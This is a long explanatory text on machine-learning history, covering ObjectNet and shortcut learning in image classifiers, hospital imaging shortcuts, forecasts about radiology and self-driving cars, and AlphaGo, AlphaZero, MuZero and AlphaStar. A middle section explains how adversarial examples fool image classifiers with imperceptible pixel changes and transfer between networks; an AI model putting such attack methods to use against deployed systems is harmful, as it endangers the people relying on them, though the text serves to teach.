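ImageNetV2 kept the new photographs as close to the old ones as possible. *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) instead deliberately departed from the way people usually photograph objects. People who post pictures online tend to show a chair upright, from the front, in a room where chairs belong, and a network can learn to rely on the angle, the viewpoint and the background.

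The MIT-led team paid Mechanical Turk workers to photograph objects in their own homes. An app picked a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations, then showed the worker a turning box to demonstrate how to position the object. The team didn't show workers an example of the object, so that they wouldn't look for a typical one. Nearly 6,000 people sent in 95,824 pictures, and the team checked each by hand and kept 50,000. Many of the rejected pictures were photographs of a screen, taken by workers who didn't own the object.

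The ObjectNet test set has 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet categories. On those 113, six well-known networks were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate than on ImageNet. ResNet-152 got 29% right on its first guess. Networks improved on both tests between 2012 and 2018, but the gap between the tests did not close.

Because the app chose rooms, camera angles and rotations at random, the team could measure the effect of each. Accuracy differed between the best and worst settings by about 15 points for room and camera angle, and 20 for rotation. When the team kept only the easier settings, accuracy returned to roughly its usual level.

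Retraining on a few examples helped less on ObjectNet than on other image collections. In the 2019 study *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith and colleagues retrained ImageNet networks on several other collections. Barbu and colleagues report that eight examples per category raised accuracy on those collections by about 37% on average. On ObjectNet, eight examples raised ResNet-152's accuracy from 29% to 39%, and 64 examples raised it only to 50%.

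The comparison with people is rough because the team asked the seven annotators, who scored around 95%, which objects were in the scene, while a network had to name the one intended object. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) argues that Barbu's team gave single-object classifiers a different task, finding an object among others. *Complementary datasets to COCO* (2022) reports that cutting out the object first improved performance by 20–30%. So clutter accounts for much of the loss, but not all of it.

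The largest improvement came from different training data. In 2021 OpenAI introduced CLIP, which had learned to match 400 million pictures from the internet with their accompanying text. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with sentences such as "a photo of a teapot" and picks the best match, so it needs no ImageNet labels. OpenAI compared CLIP with a ResNet that also scored 76.2% on ImageNet. On ImageNetV2, CLIP scored 70.1% and the ResNet 64.3%. On ObjectNet, the scores were 72.3% and 32.6%.

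CLIP therefore did much better elsewhere without a higher benchmark score, and two networks with equal scores can have learned very different things. It is harder to say how much of CLIP's advantage comes from its method and how much from having seen a greater variety of pictures. Newer systems are tested against the same flawed labels. Volkov and colleagues found that ImageNet's problems carry over into test sets derived from it, so small differences between the leading models of 2025 and 2026 on these tests mean little.

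### A cat with the skin of an elephant

ObjectNet shows which conditions cause classifiers to make more errors, but not what information they use instead of the object. The usual explanation is that a network's layers build up to the shapes of whole objects. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested whether networks instead rely mostly on surface patterns such as fur.

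Researchers made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People saw each picture for three tenths of a second and chose one of 16 categories. Four networks classified the same pictures. The table covers only answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

| Viewer | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
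|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The networks could also learn to use shape. The researchers redrew all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless as a clue, and trained a new ResNet-50 on these images. When shape and texture conflicted, it chose the shape 81% of the time. It also coped better with most kinds of visual noise, but its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. Training on both sets and then briefly on ImageNet alone raised accuracy to 76.7%, slightly above the standard network's.

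The bias toward texture came largely from the task. Texture was enough to do well on ImageNet, so training put little pressure on networks to learn anything else. A network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the shape of a dog, still reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, but only 10.0% on the repainted pictures.

This is an example of shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. In the paper's simplest demonstration, a small network was trained to tell stars from moons using pictures in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. The network learned to rely on position, so it scored well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than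 guessing once the shapes moved to other corners.

The classifier could not have learned from the training pictures that it should rely on shape, and a randomly chosen test set would have hidden the problem, as it did for the taxi program. Such coincidences are common in photographs. Cows usually stand on grass, so a network may fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Another network described an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

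### Pictures altered to deceive

The oldest of these experiments appeared in December 2013, little more than a year after AlexNet's win. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), including Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators, reported that they could make a network misclassify a picture by changing it so slightly that people saw no difference.

The method turns training around. To make what the team called an adversarial example, an attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels until the network gives a chosen wrong answer. The computer looks for a change r to the picture x that minimises

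c × (size of r) + (error when the target label is l)

where l is the wrong label and c sets how heavily the size of the change counts. The pixels must also stay within their normal range.

With this method the team altered a series of photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly, so that it labeled them all "ostrich". The average change over 64 examples was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital picture. The team succeeded with every picture they tried, on all the networks they studied.

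Random noise does far less damage than deliberate changes to an image. In a test with handwritten digits, strong noise made the digits almost unreadable to people, but a network still got 51% right. Deliberate changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero.

One explanation, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), is that the networks are largely linear, meaning that their units mostly add up weighted inputs. In a unit with 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1, changing one input by 0.01 changes the sum by only 0.001. But an attacker who knows the weights can raise every input with a positive weight by 0.01 and lower every input with a negative weight by the same amount. These changes add up and move the sum by 1. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 0.03.

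The altered pictures sometimes fooled other networks too. When handwritten digits were altered to fool one small network, another with layers half the size misclassified 20.3% of them. Larger random noise caused no errors. An attacker may therefore not need access to the network under attack. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed adding such altered pictures to the training set, which made their network more accurate on handwritten digits. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still treats the weakness as a general property of these networks.

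Adversarial examples test the worst case, and ordinary photographs rarely come close to it. Making a classifier better at handling one may not help with the other. Recht and colleagues took a network trained to resist deliberate changes and tested it on new photographs for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures. It lost about as much accuracy as its score on the original test images predicted. A hospital worried about a new X-ray machine therefore needs a different test from a company worried about attackers.

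### Hospitals and clinics

Most organisations retrain an ImageNet network on their own pictures before using it. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks with higher ImageNet scores usually did better after retraining, which supports the benchmark. But most of their test collections, like ImageNet, consisted of photographs from the web. In 2023, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt tested networks on six practical tasks with pictures from other sources (*Does Progress on ImageNet Transfer to Real-World Datasets?*). On several of these tasks, a higher ImageNet score brought no consistent gain.

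Medical scans can contain shortcuts that a classifier uses but a radiologist would never think of using. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from several American hospital systems. Geirhos and colleagues recount that accuracy was surprisingly low on scans from hospitals that had not supplied training images. The network could identify a scan's hospital system with near-perfect accuracy, for example from a metal marker that technicians place in the picture.

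In Zech's data, about 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A program that recognised only the hospital would therefore have ranked patients fairly well by their likelihood of pneumonia, and it would have got credit for this on a test set that mixed X-rays from both hospitals.

Google's screening program for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, was more than 90% accurate in laboratory tests, about as good as a specialist. Emma Beede and colleagues at Google then followed its use in 11 clinics in Thailand, where nurses photographed patients' eyes and normally waited weeks for a specialist's opinion. They reported in 2020 that in the first six months the program rejected 21% of 1,838 images because their quality was too low to grade.

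Many clinics had no room that nurses could darken properly, so the photographs came out dim or blurred. The program's strict image-quality threshold was a sensible precaution against unreliable results. But patients whose images it rejected had to visit a specialist elsewhere, even when a nurse could see nothing wrong. Slow internet connections also kept patients waiting. An accuracy figure based only on usable images would not have reflected these problems.

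### The forecast about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who had supervised the work on AlexNet, told a Toronto audience that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

Hinton's forecast was wrong about jobs. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, according to an article by Deena Mousa in *Works in Progress*, and radiologists were among the best-paid doctors in the country. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only the reading of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

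He has a better case on reading images. In 2023, Kristina Lång and colleagues reported on a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening with about 80,000 women. In one group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, a program sorted the scans by risk, and most needed only one radiologist. The second group's radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 in the first, and did 44% fewer readings. But the trial tested doctors working with a program, in a country with an organised screening system, so it doesn't show whether the program could work alone.

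Hinton seems to have mistakenly treated a radiologist's job as one classification task. Radiologists also choose scans, talk to other doctors and patients, and deal with unusual cases, for which there are few training examples. Cheaper readings can also increase demand for scans.

### The forecasts about self-driving cars

Car makers and technology companies were just as confident. Elon Musk said in December 2015 that Tesla would achieve complete autonomy in about two years, and in October 2016 he promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. Ford announced in August 2016 that it would have cars without steering wheels or pedals in a ride service by 2021. Neither company met its deadline, and Ford dropped its plan in 2022, when it closed its self-driving partner, Argo AI.

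Driverless taxis arrived later and in fewer places than expected. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, started offering the public rides without safety drivers in Phoenix in October 2020. By the spring of 2025 it was also carrying paying passengers in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Tesla began a small taxi service in Austin that June, with an employee in the passenger seat.

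The best evidence on safety comes from Waymo itself. A peer-reviewed 2025 study by its researchers covered 56.7 million driverless miles and estimated 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of road. Serious crashes are rare, so that percentage is less certain than the figures for minor ones, and it applies only to the cities where Waymo operates.

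That restriction is part of Waymo's method. The company maps an area in detail and tests its cars there before it admits passengers, which keeps road conditions close to those in which the cars were tested. Musk, by contrast, had promised a car that could cross a continent through any weather and roadworks.

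## How did AlphaGo beat the best human players?

Go lacks the variety that held back self-driving cars. The board never changes, the rules are short, and a program can practise by playing millions of games against itself. Even so, no program beat one of the world's top players until March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol of South Korea four games to one. AlphaGo combined neural networks with a search method that Go programmers had used for ten years. By the end of 2019, DeepMind had built successors that worked without human games, then without a design specific to Go, and finally without being given the rules to use in their search.

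### Why the chess recipe failed

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 intersections of a 19 by 19 grid. A player captures stones by filling every empty point next to them, and wins by controlling more of the board. A typical position allows about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess, so looking four moves ahead means examining about 3.9 billion lines of play in Go and 1.5 million in chess.

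Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, and *Learning to Play* gives 10⁴⁷ for chess. (CNRS News' *Human vs Machine*, an article from a French research agency, gives 10¹²⁰ for chess, but that is an old estimate of the number of possible games.)

Size is only part of the difficulty, since no computer can examine all 10⁴⁷ chess positions either. Deep Blue looked some moves ahead and then scored the positions it reached. Chess positions are fairly easy to score, because a player who is a rook ahead is usually winning. In Go every stone is worth the same, and a group that looks safe may be lost in a fight that ends 30 moves later. Maddison, Huang and colleagues call the difficulty of scoring positions the most frequently cited reason Go is hard for computers (*Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2014). They add that many researchers had concluded that no program could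 learn to do it.

### Scoring a position by playing it out

Monte Carlo tree search avoids the problem by simulating games to the end, where the winner is easy to determine. If a computer plays 1,000 random games from a position and Black wins 600, the position scores 0.6 for Black. The moves in these games are terrible, but Black will still win more of them from a good position than from a bad one.

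CNRS News dates the basic idea to 1993. In 2006 researchers added a tree, which is a growing record of the moves tried so far. Each simulation has four steps:

1. The program starts at the current position and follows moves already in the tree. It prefers moves with good results but sometimes tries ones it has rarely visited.
2. When it reaches a position that is not in the tree, it adds it.
3. It plays the rest of the game at random, or by simple rules, and notes the winner.
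4. It updates the visit count and average result of every move along the path.

After thousands of simulations, the program has spent most of its search on the most promising moves. Aske Plaat, the computer scientist who wrote *Learning to Play*, recalls that this went against what his generation had learned about game programs. They had been taught that a program should check every move, because a harmless-looking one can hide a deep attack. The new method deliberately skipped moves and played Go much better.

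By 2014 the best Go programs played like strong amateurs, well short of top professionals. MoGo, which David Silver helped create before leading the work on AlphaGo, beat a professional in 2008, but with a head start. CNRS News reports that the other wins over professionals up to 2013 also came with a head start or on a small 9 by 9 board. Programmers were improving the programs' search by giving it more knowledge of good moves, and Maddison and colleagues report that many people believed this knowledge was the bottleneck.

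### A network that predicts human moves

A strong player sees at a glance that most of the 250 legal moves are pointless. Maddison's team, which included Silver and AlexNet's co-author Ilya Sutskever, tried to train a convolutional network to do the same. They treated the board as a 19 by 19 picture and used 29.4 million positions from KGS, an internet Go server. The label for each position was the move the human player had made, so the network chose among the board's 361 points instead of AlexNet's 1,000 kinds of object.

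The best network had 12 layers and predicted the human's move in 55% of new positions. Some of the strongest Go programs predicted 35% and 39% of moves, and one of the researchers, a 6-dan amateur, predicted about 52% on a sample. Small gains in prediction made a large difference in play. A three-layer network with 48% accuracy won 62% of its games against GnuGo, a traditional search program, while the 12-layer network won 97%. Both networks played the move they rated most probable, without looking ahead.

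The move the human player chose was among the network's top ten 94% of the time, so a search guided by the network could ignore most other moves. But without search, the network won only 11% of its games against Pachi, a leading Monte Carlo program, when Pachi ran 100,000 simulations per move.

AlphaGo's policy network, which gives each possible move a probability, had 13 layers, slightly more than its predecessor. In *AlphaGo*, DeepMind's announcement of the program, Silver and Hassabis (2016) report that the network learned from 30 million human moves and could predict the human move 57% of the time. They give the previous record as 44%, which came from Clark and Storkey's *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014). But Silver's own team had already reached 55% in 2014, so this stage brought only a small improvement.

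The training games came from KGS, a Go server open to players of every rank. DeepMind's 2016 paper in *Nature* describes the players as 6 to 9 dan on that server, which mostly meant strong amateurs. Some accounts, including CNRS News, nonetheless describe the games as professional.

### From imitating to winning

A network trained on human moves also learns human mistakes. DeepMind therefore copied the policy network and improved the copy by reinforcement learning. The copy played against earlier versions of itself. After each game, training made all its moves slightly more likely if it had won and slightly less likely if it had lost. Winning games also reinforced blunders, but over many games good moves appear more often in wins. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that choosing the earlier versions at random kept the network from overfitting to a single opponent.

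According to *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025), the improved network won 80% of its games against the network that imitated human moves. It also won 85% of its games against the Go program Pachi, still without any search.

The third component was the value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. It has almost the same layout as the policy network but produces a single number. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same final result, so a network trained on complete games can memorise how each game ended instead of learning to judge positions. To avoid this, DeepMind had the improved policy network play itself to create 30 million new positions, as *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (2017) describes. Each position came from a separate game, according to the *Nature* paper.

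When AlphaGo's search reached a new position, it combined two estimates of the result:

score = (1 − λ) × (value network's estimate) + λ × (result of one quick playout)

AlphaGo used a λ (lambda) of 0.5, which gave equal weight to the value network's estimate and the playout's result. If the value network estimated a 0.7 chance of winning and the playout ended in a loss, which counts as 0, the position scored 0.35. Each playout took very little time because it used a much faster and weaker policy than the main network.

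### Choosing which move to search

The networks and the search come together in the rule for choosing the next move to explore. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives it in this form, where the program picks the move with the highest total:

Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability the policy network gives the move, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. In this example, c is 1 and the search has made 22 visits, split between two moves.

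| Move | P | Q | Visits | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.50 | 20 | 0.50 + 0.6 × 4.69 / 21 | 0.634 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.55 | 2 | 0.55 + 0.1 × 4.69 / 3 | 0.706 |

The program searches B next, although the policy network gives A six times the probability. If B's average stays at 0.55, B gets three visits in a row before A has the higher total again. But if the first of those visits scores only 0.10, B's average drops to 0.40 and the search returns to A immediately. So the network's probability, P, largely determines which moves the search tries first, and the average score, Q, increasingly determines which ones it keeps exploring.

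AlphaGo took P, the initial probability its search gave each move, from the network that imitated humans, even though the self-play version was the stronger player. This worked better, according to the *Nature* paper, perhaps because people consider a more varied set of good moves.

Running on a single computer, AlphaGo lost only one of 500 games against the leading Go programs. A larger version that ran on many machines was even stronger, and DeepMind used it against human professionals.

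### The matches

| Opponent | Date | Main conditions | AlphaGo's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan Hui, formal games | October 2015 | One hour each, then 30-second periods | 5–0 |
| Fan Hui, informal games | October 2015 | 30-second periods only | 3–2 |
| Lee Sedol | March 2016 | Two hours each, then 60-second periods | 4–1 |
| Top professionals online | December 2016 – January 2017 | Fast games | 60–0 |
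| Ke Jie | May 2017 | Three hours each, then 60-second periods | 3–0 |

All of these were even games on a full-size board. Fan Hui was the European champion, but CNRS News put him around 600th or 700th in the world. It also cited experts who thought that he had led for much of the match and that a stronger player would have won comfortably. Fan Hui also beat this early version twice in the informal games, a fact that reports of the 5–0 result often leave out.

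AlphaGo played differently from earlier programs. Toby Manning, who refereed the match, said in Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* that he couldn't tell from the moves which player was the computer. Other programs, he said, would make a series of sensible moves and then suddenly start playing badly. Fan compared AlphaGo to a wall because it was so stable, and blamed his mistakes partly on tiredness and the pressure to win.

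DeepMind improved AlphaGo over the next five months. The program then played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles. AlphaGo won the first three games, lost the fourth and won the fifth.

By 2016, Ke Jie of China was the top-ranked Go player. Hassabis (2026) calls Lee the world champion in his tenth-anniversary account, *From games to biology and beyond*, but Go has several international titles rather than one world championship. The stronger evidence that AlphaGo had surpassed every human therefore came later. Around New Year 2017, an anonymous account named "Master" won 60 online games against leading professionals, including Ke, before DeepMind revealed that it was AlphaGo. Those games were quick, which favours a computer, but Ke also lost all three games of a match in which each player had three hours.

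Ke Jie lost the first game of his 2017 match against AlphaGo by half a point, the smallest possible margin, but that doesn't mean he nearly won. AlphaGo's training rewarded a win by half a point as much as a win by 50, so the program tended to choose safe moves even when they reduced its lead.

### Move 37 and move 78

In the second game against Lee, AlphaGo's 37th move was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone, on the fifth line from the edge. Players had traditionally avoided fifth-line shoulder hits early in the game because they let the opponent take too much territory along the side. Fast Company Middle East's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis on the long game of AI* reports that some spectators wondered whether Aja Huang, the DeepMind scientist who placed AlphaGo's stones, had put the stone in the wrong place. Lee was out smoking on a balcony and looked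 amazed when he returned.

Hassabis writes that about a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win. It is hard to know how decisive the move was, because he heads the company that built the program and nobody can replay the match without it. *Wired* reported that AlphaGo estimated a probability of about one in 10,000 that a human would play the move.

The selection rule gives an untried move an exploration bonus of only 0.01 when P is 0.0001, c is 1 and 10,000 visits have already been made. Such a move can collect most of the visits only if its results are better than those of its rivals. Move 37 is therefore good evidence that AlphaGo's search and value network could override the move preferences it had learned from human games. Whether the move was creative depends on the standard. Hassabis calls it creative, but he told Fast Company that it fell short of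 the highest kind of creativity, which would mean inventing a game as deep and beautiful as Go.

Lee was behind in the fourth game when he played move 78, wedging a white stone between two black ones in the centre of the board. *Wired* reported that AlphaGo had put the odds of a human playing this move, too, at about one in 10,000. Hassabis wrote on Twitter that AlphaGo made a mistake on move 79, when it estimated its chance of winning at 70%, and that the estimate fell only around move 87. AlphaGo later resigned.

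AlphaGo had found move 37 despite giving it a low probability, but the low probability it gave Lee's wedge probably hurt it. Its search rarely examined replies that got almost no bonus, so it had probably done little to prepare for the wedge. More seriously, the program misjudged the position for several moves after Lee played it. AlphaGo's excellent record against strong players hadn't ruled out a type of position that its networks scored inaccurately, and researchers later found such weaknesses in KataGo, a stronger program.

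In a 2019 interview with the Yonhap news agency, Lee said that his famous move should not have worked against correct play, and he attributed his win to a bug in AlphaGo.

### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which was given the rules of Go but no human games. It combined the policy and value networks into a single network with two outputs, and it used no playouts. It began with random weights, so its moves in the first games were nearly random.

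AlphaGo Zero improved by using its own search as a teacher. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 40%. The search then makes 1,600 simulations, of which 400 go to A and 1,200 to B. The search has looked ahead and the network hasn't, so the visit shares, 25% and 75%, are probably a better guide. They become the training target for the network's probabilities, while the final result of the game becomes the target for its estimate of the winner. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, give the error that training reduces, apart from a small penalty on large weights:

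error = (z − v)² − sum over moves of (visit share × log p)

Here z is the result (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), v is the network's estimate of it, and p is the network's probability for each move. If v was 0.2 and the player won, the first part is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second part is 0.81 for the network's 60–40 split, and would fall to 0.56 if the network matched the search. A better network makes the next search stronger, and a stronger search provides better targets.

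After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that beat Lee, which had trained for months. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days. It then beat the version that beat Lee by 100 games to 0, according to *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). DeepMind also trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games. This network won 89 of 100 games against "Master", the version that had been unbeaten online.

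*Learning to Play* describes how AlphaGo Zero rediscovered joseki, the standard sequences of moves in the corners. It found simple ones first and harder ones later, and came to prefer some variations that people had not used. The network still depended on search, without which the program's rating was about 2,000 Elo points lower, on a scale where a 400-point gap gives the stronger player ten-to-one odds of winning.

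Silver told Agence France-Presse that the result showed algorithms mattered much more than computing power or data. Reports often supported this by saying that AlphaGo Zero needed only four of Google's AI chips, while the version that beat Lee had used 48. Those figures are for playing a match, and generating millions of training games took far more hardware, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much computing power learning required.

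### AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero still took advantage of features specific to Go. For example, a Go position can be rotated or reflected without changing its value, so the program made eight training examples from each position. AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017, dropped this step and used the same algorithm and almost the same settings for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). DeepMind trained a separate network for each game and tested each one in 100 games against a leading program.

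| Game | Training time | Training games | Opponent | Won / drawn / lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish | 28 / 72 / 0 |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90 / 2 / 8 |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero (three-day version) | 60 / 0 / 40 |

The short training times depended on 5,000 chips that generated games and another 64 that trained the network.

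Chess was the most surprising case because engineers had spent decades refining programs like Stockfish, which used hand-designed scoring and examined 70 million positions a second. AlphaZero examined only 80,000 a second, and Silver and colleagues suggest that it made up for this by concentrating on the most promising moves. They also suggest that Monte Carlo tree search suits neural networks because it averages the evaluations of many positions, so errors tend to cancel out. A traditional chess search assumes the best move for each side at every step, so one badly overrated position can determine the final choice.

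Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's creators, objected to the match conditions. Stockfish had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions and had to spend exactly one minute on each move, although it was designed to save time for difficult ones. DeepMind addressed much of this criticism in the 2018 *Science* version of the paper, which reported 1,000 games with three hours for each side plus 15 seconds a move. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest, so it was stronger than Stockfish, but by less than reports of its overnight mastery of chess had implied.

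AlphaZero also started with some knowledge built in by its designers. They gave it the complete rules, which its search used to work out the position after each move, and they arranged its inputs and outputs to fit each game's board and pieces. Like the Atari networks, a network trained on one game was useless at another.

### MuZero

MuZero removed the rules from the search. This matters outside board games, because nobody can write down exact rules for what will happen when a robot moves its arm. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe three learned functions:

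- The first turns the current board or screen into a list of numbers, the hidden state.
- The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
- The third takes a hidden state and estimates the best moves and the likely final outcome.

The search runs entirely on these hidden states. Training requires only that the predicted rewards, moves and outcomes match what happens in the next few steps of real play. The hidden states don't have to look like a board or contain enough information to redraw one.

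MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go, with a smaller network. Its searches during training took about a tenth of a second each, but in Go its learned model still worked as well as the true rules when searches lasted ten seconds. DeepMind also trained it on 57 Atari games, for about 12 hours each. On a scale where a professional games tester scores 100%, its median score was 2,041%, and it beat the previous best learning system in 42 of the games.

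MuZero still failed at some games, which the median doesn't show. It scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, a game DeepMind's first Atari player had also failed at. Longer searches also helped much less in Atari than in Go, which the researchers attribute to MuZero's model being less accurate in Atari.

MuZero had some access to the rules, despite the paper's phrase "without any knowledge of the game rules". Its designers gave it the list of legal moves for the current position, though not for the later positions it considered in its search. It also learned by playing millions of moves in a real copy of the game, which enforced the rules and reported the winner. A robot would need a good simulator to practise on that scale.

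### What happened to human Go

Manning had predicted in January 2016 that players would want to use the software to find their mistakes. DeepMind never released AlphaGo, but volunteers used its published methods to build free programs such as Leela Zero. Professionals began to study with these programs.

To measure AlphaGo's effect on human play, Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a superhuman Go program to rate 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They reported in a 2023 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that the quality of moves had changed little for decades, then rose clearly after AlphaGo. Players also made more novel moves, meaning ones that departed from all earlier recorded games, and these were better on average than earlier novel moves.

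Sukwoong Choi and colleagues examined about 750,000 professional moves from the years around the first public release of such a program. They found that play improved most early in the game, when the position is most open, and that younger players gained more than older ones. The timing of the improvement suggests that players learned mainly by analyzing their own positions with a program, and less by watching AlphaGo's games.

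Both studies use a program to rate moves, so part of the improvement comes from people learning to copy programs. Copying is easiest in the opening, where players can memorise sequences at home. But the programs beat every human, so their ratings are the best available measure of a move's quality, and copying can't easily explain why moves without precedent improved too.

Lee retired in November 2019 and told Yonhap that even if he became the best player in the world, there was an entity that could not be defeated. By the match's tenth anniversary in March 2026, he was an adjunct professor at UNIST, a South Korean science university. In a statement included in Hassabis's account, Lee called AlphaGo a "roadmap from the future" and said it had shown that AI was a reality arriving on people's doorsteps. Hassabis says the match convinced him that the technology was ready for scientific problems,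 and DeepMind turned next to predicting the shapes of proteins.

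## How did learned agents reach the top ranks of StarCraft II and Dota 2?

In Go, both players see the whole board and have time to think before each move. StarCraft II and Dota 2, two video games that professionals play for large prizes, hide much of the battlefield and run in real time. In 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league on StarCraft II's public server. The same year, OpenAI Five beat the world champions at a restricted form of Dota 2. Both programs learned mostly by playing against versions of themselves, but AlphaStar also relied on nearly a million recorded human games, and OpenAI Five used a reward that its designers wrote by hand.

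### What these games add to Go

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in which two players each gather resources, build a base, raise an army and try to destroy all of the other's buildings. A game usually lasts about ten minutes. Each player chooses one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg), which have different units and need different strategies.

StarCraft II players see only the parts of the map near their own units, so they have to scout and guess the rest. The game advances every 45 milliseconds, whether or not a player has decided what to do. Each action specifies what to do, which units should do it, and where. This gives about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, compared with about 250 legal moves in Go (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*).

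Strategies can also beat each other in a circle, so no single plan is best against every opponent. Roughly speaking, an early attack beats a player who has spent everything on the economy, strong early defences beat the attack, and a player who invests in the economy eventually outgrows one who built defences.

According to Vinyals and colleagues, no earlier StarCraft program had beaten a professional or even a strong casual player. The best ones had advantages no person could have, such as tens of thousands of actions a minute or a view of the entire map.

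Dota 2 is a team battle game that grew out of real-time strategy. Each of the five players on a team controls a single hero instead of an army, and a team wins by destroying a building called the Ancient in the enemy's base. The game also runs in real time and hides information from players, and a match lasts about 45 minutes.

### Learning from human replays

AlphaStar's network chooses each action directly, without searching ahead as AlphaGo did. It takes in a list of the visible units and a small overview map, and keeps a memory of earlier inputs. It doesn't have to compare all 10²⁶ possible actions because it picks an action one part at a time, with each choice depending on the earlier ones. If an action had three parts with 100 options each, there would be a million combinations, but the network would only have to choose from 100 options three times.

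DeepMind began with supervised learning, training the network to predict each human action in 971,000 replays from the top 22% of players. It then trained the network further on 16,000 games won by very highly rated players, which raised its win rate against the game's built-in "elite" opponent from 87% to 96% in Protoss games. On the public server, the imitation-only version was better than 84% of players.

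DeepMind also summarized the player's strategy in each replay by listing the first 20 buildings and units they made and everything they had during the game. The network received this summary as an extra input for most of the training, so it learned how people carry out many different plans. DeepMind could later have it follow a particular one.

### Practice without losing the human strategies

Reinforcement learning came next. An agent received a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and no reward during the game.

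When the reward comes so late, an agent can get stuck on one strategy. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units. If it builds aircraft instead, it will handle them badly and lose more often, so training will steer it back to ground units. Aircraft would help it win more often only after a long sequence of correct actions, which random experiments almost never produce.

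DeepMind used the human games in three ways to preserve such strategies. Each agent started from the imitation network. It then received a penalty whenever its choices diverged from that network's. In some games it also earned extra reward for following a build order taken from a human replay.

Like AlphaGo, AlphaStar had a value network that estimated the likely result of a game, and training used these estimates to judge the agent's actions. During training, the value network also received information about the opponent's hidden units, which raised the agent's average win rate from 22% to 82% in one trial. This gave AlphaStar no unfair advantage in real matches, because the part of the system that chose actions never received this information, and DeepMind didn't need the value network after training.

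### Why self-play can go in circles

Self-play worked well in Go, but it can fail. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which announced the agent's final version, uses rock-paper-scissors to explain how. Suppose an agent usually plays rock. The next version learns to play paper, the one after that learns scissors, and the third goes back to rock. Each version beats the one before it, but after three rounds the agent is no better than when it started.

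A StarCraft agent can likewise forget how to beat an old strategy once its current opponent stops using it. One remedy is to practise against all earlier versions equally often, but this wastes many games on opponents the agent beats every time. DeepMind gave difficult opponents more of the games:

weight = (1 − win rate)ᵖ

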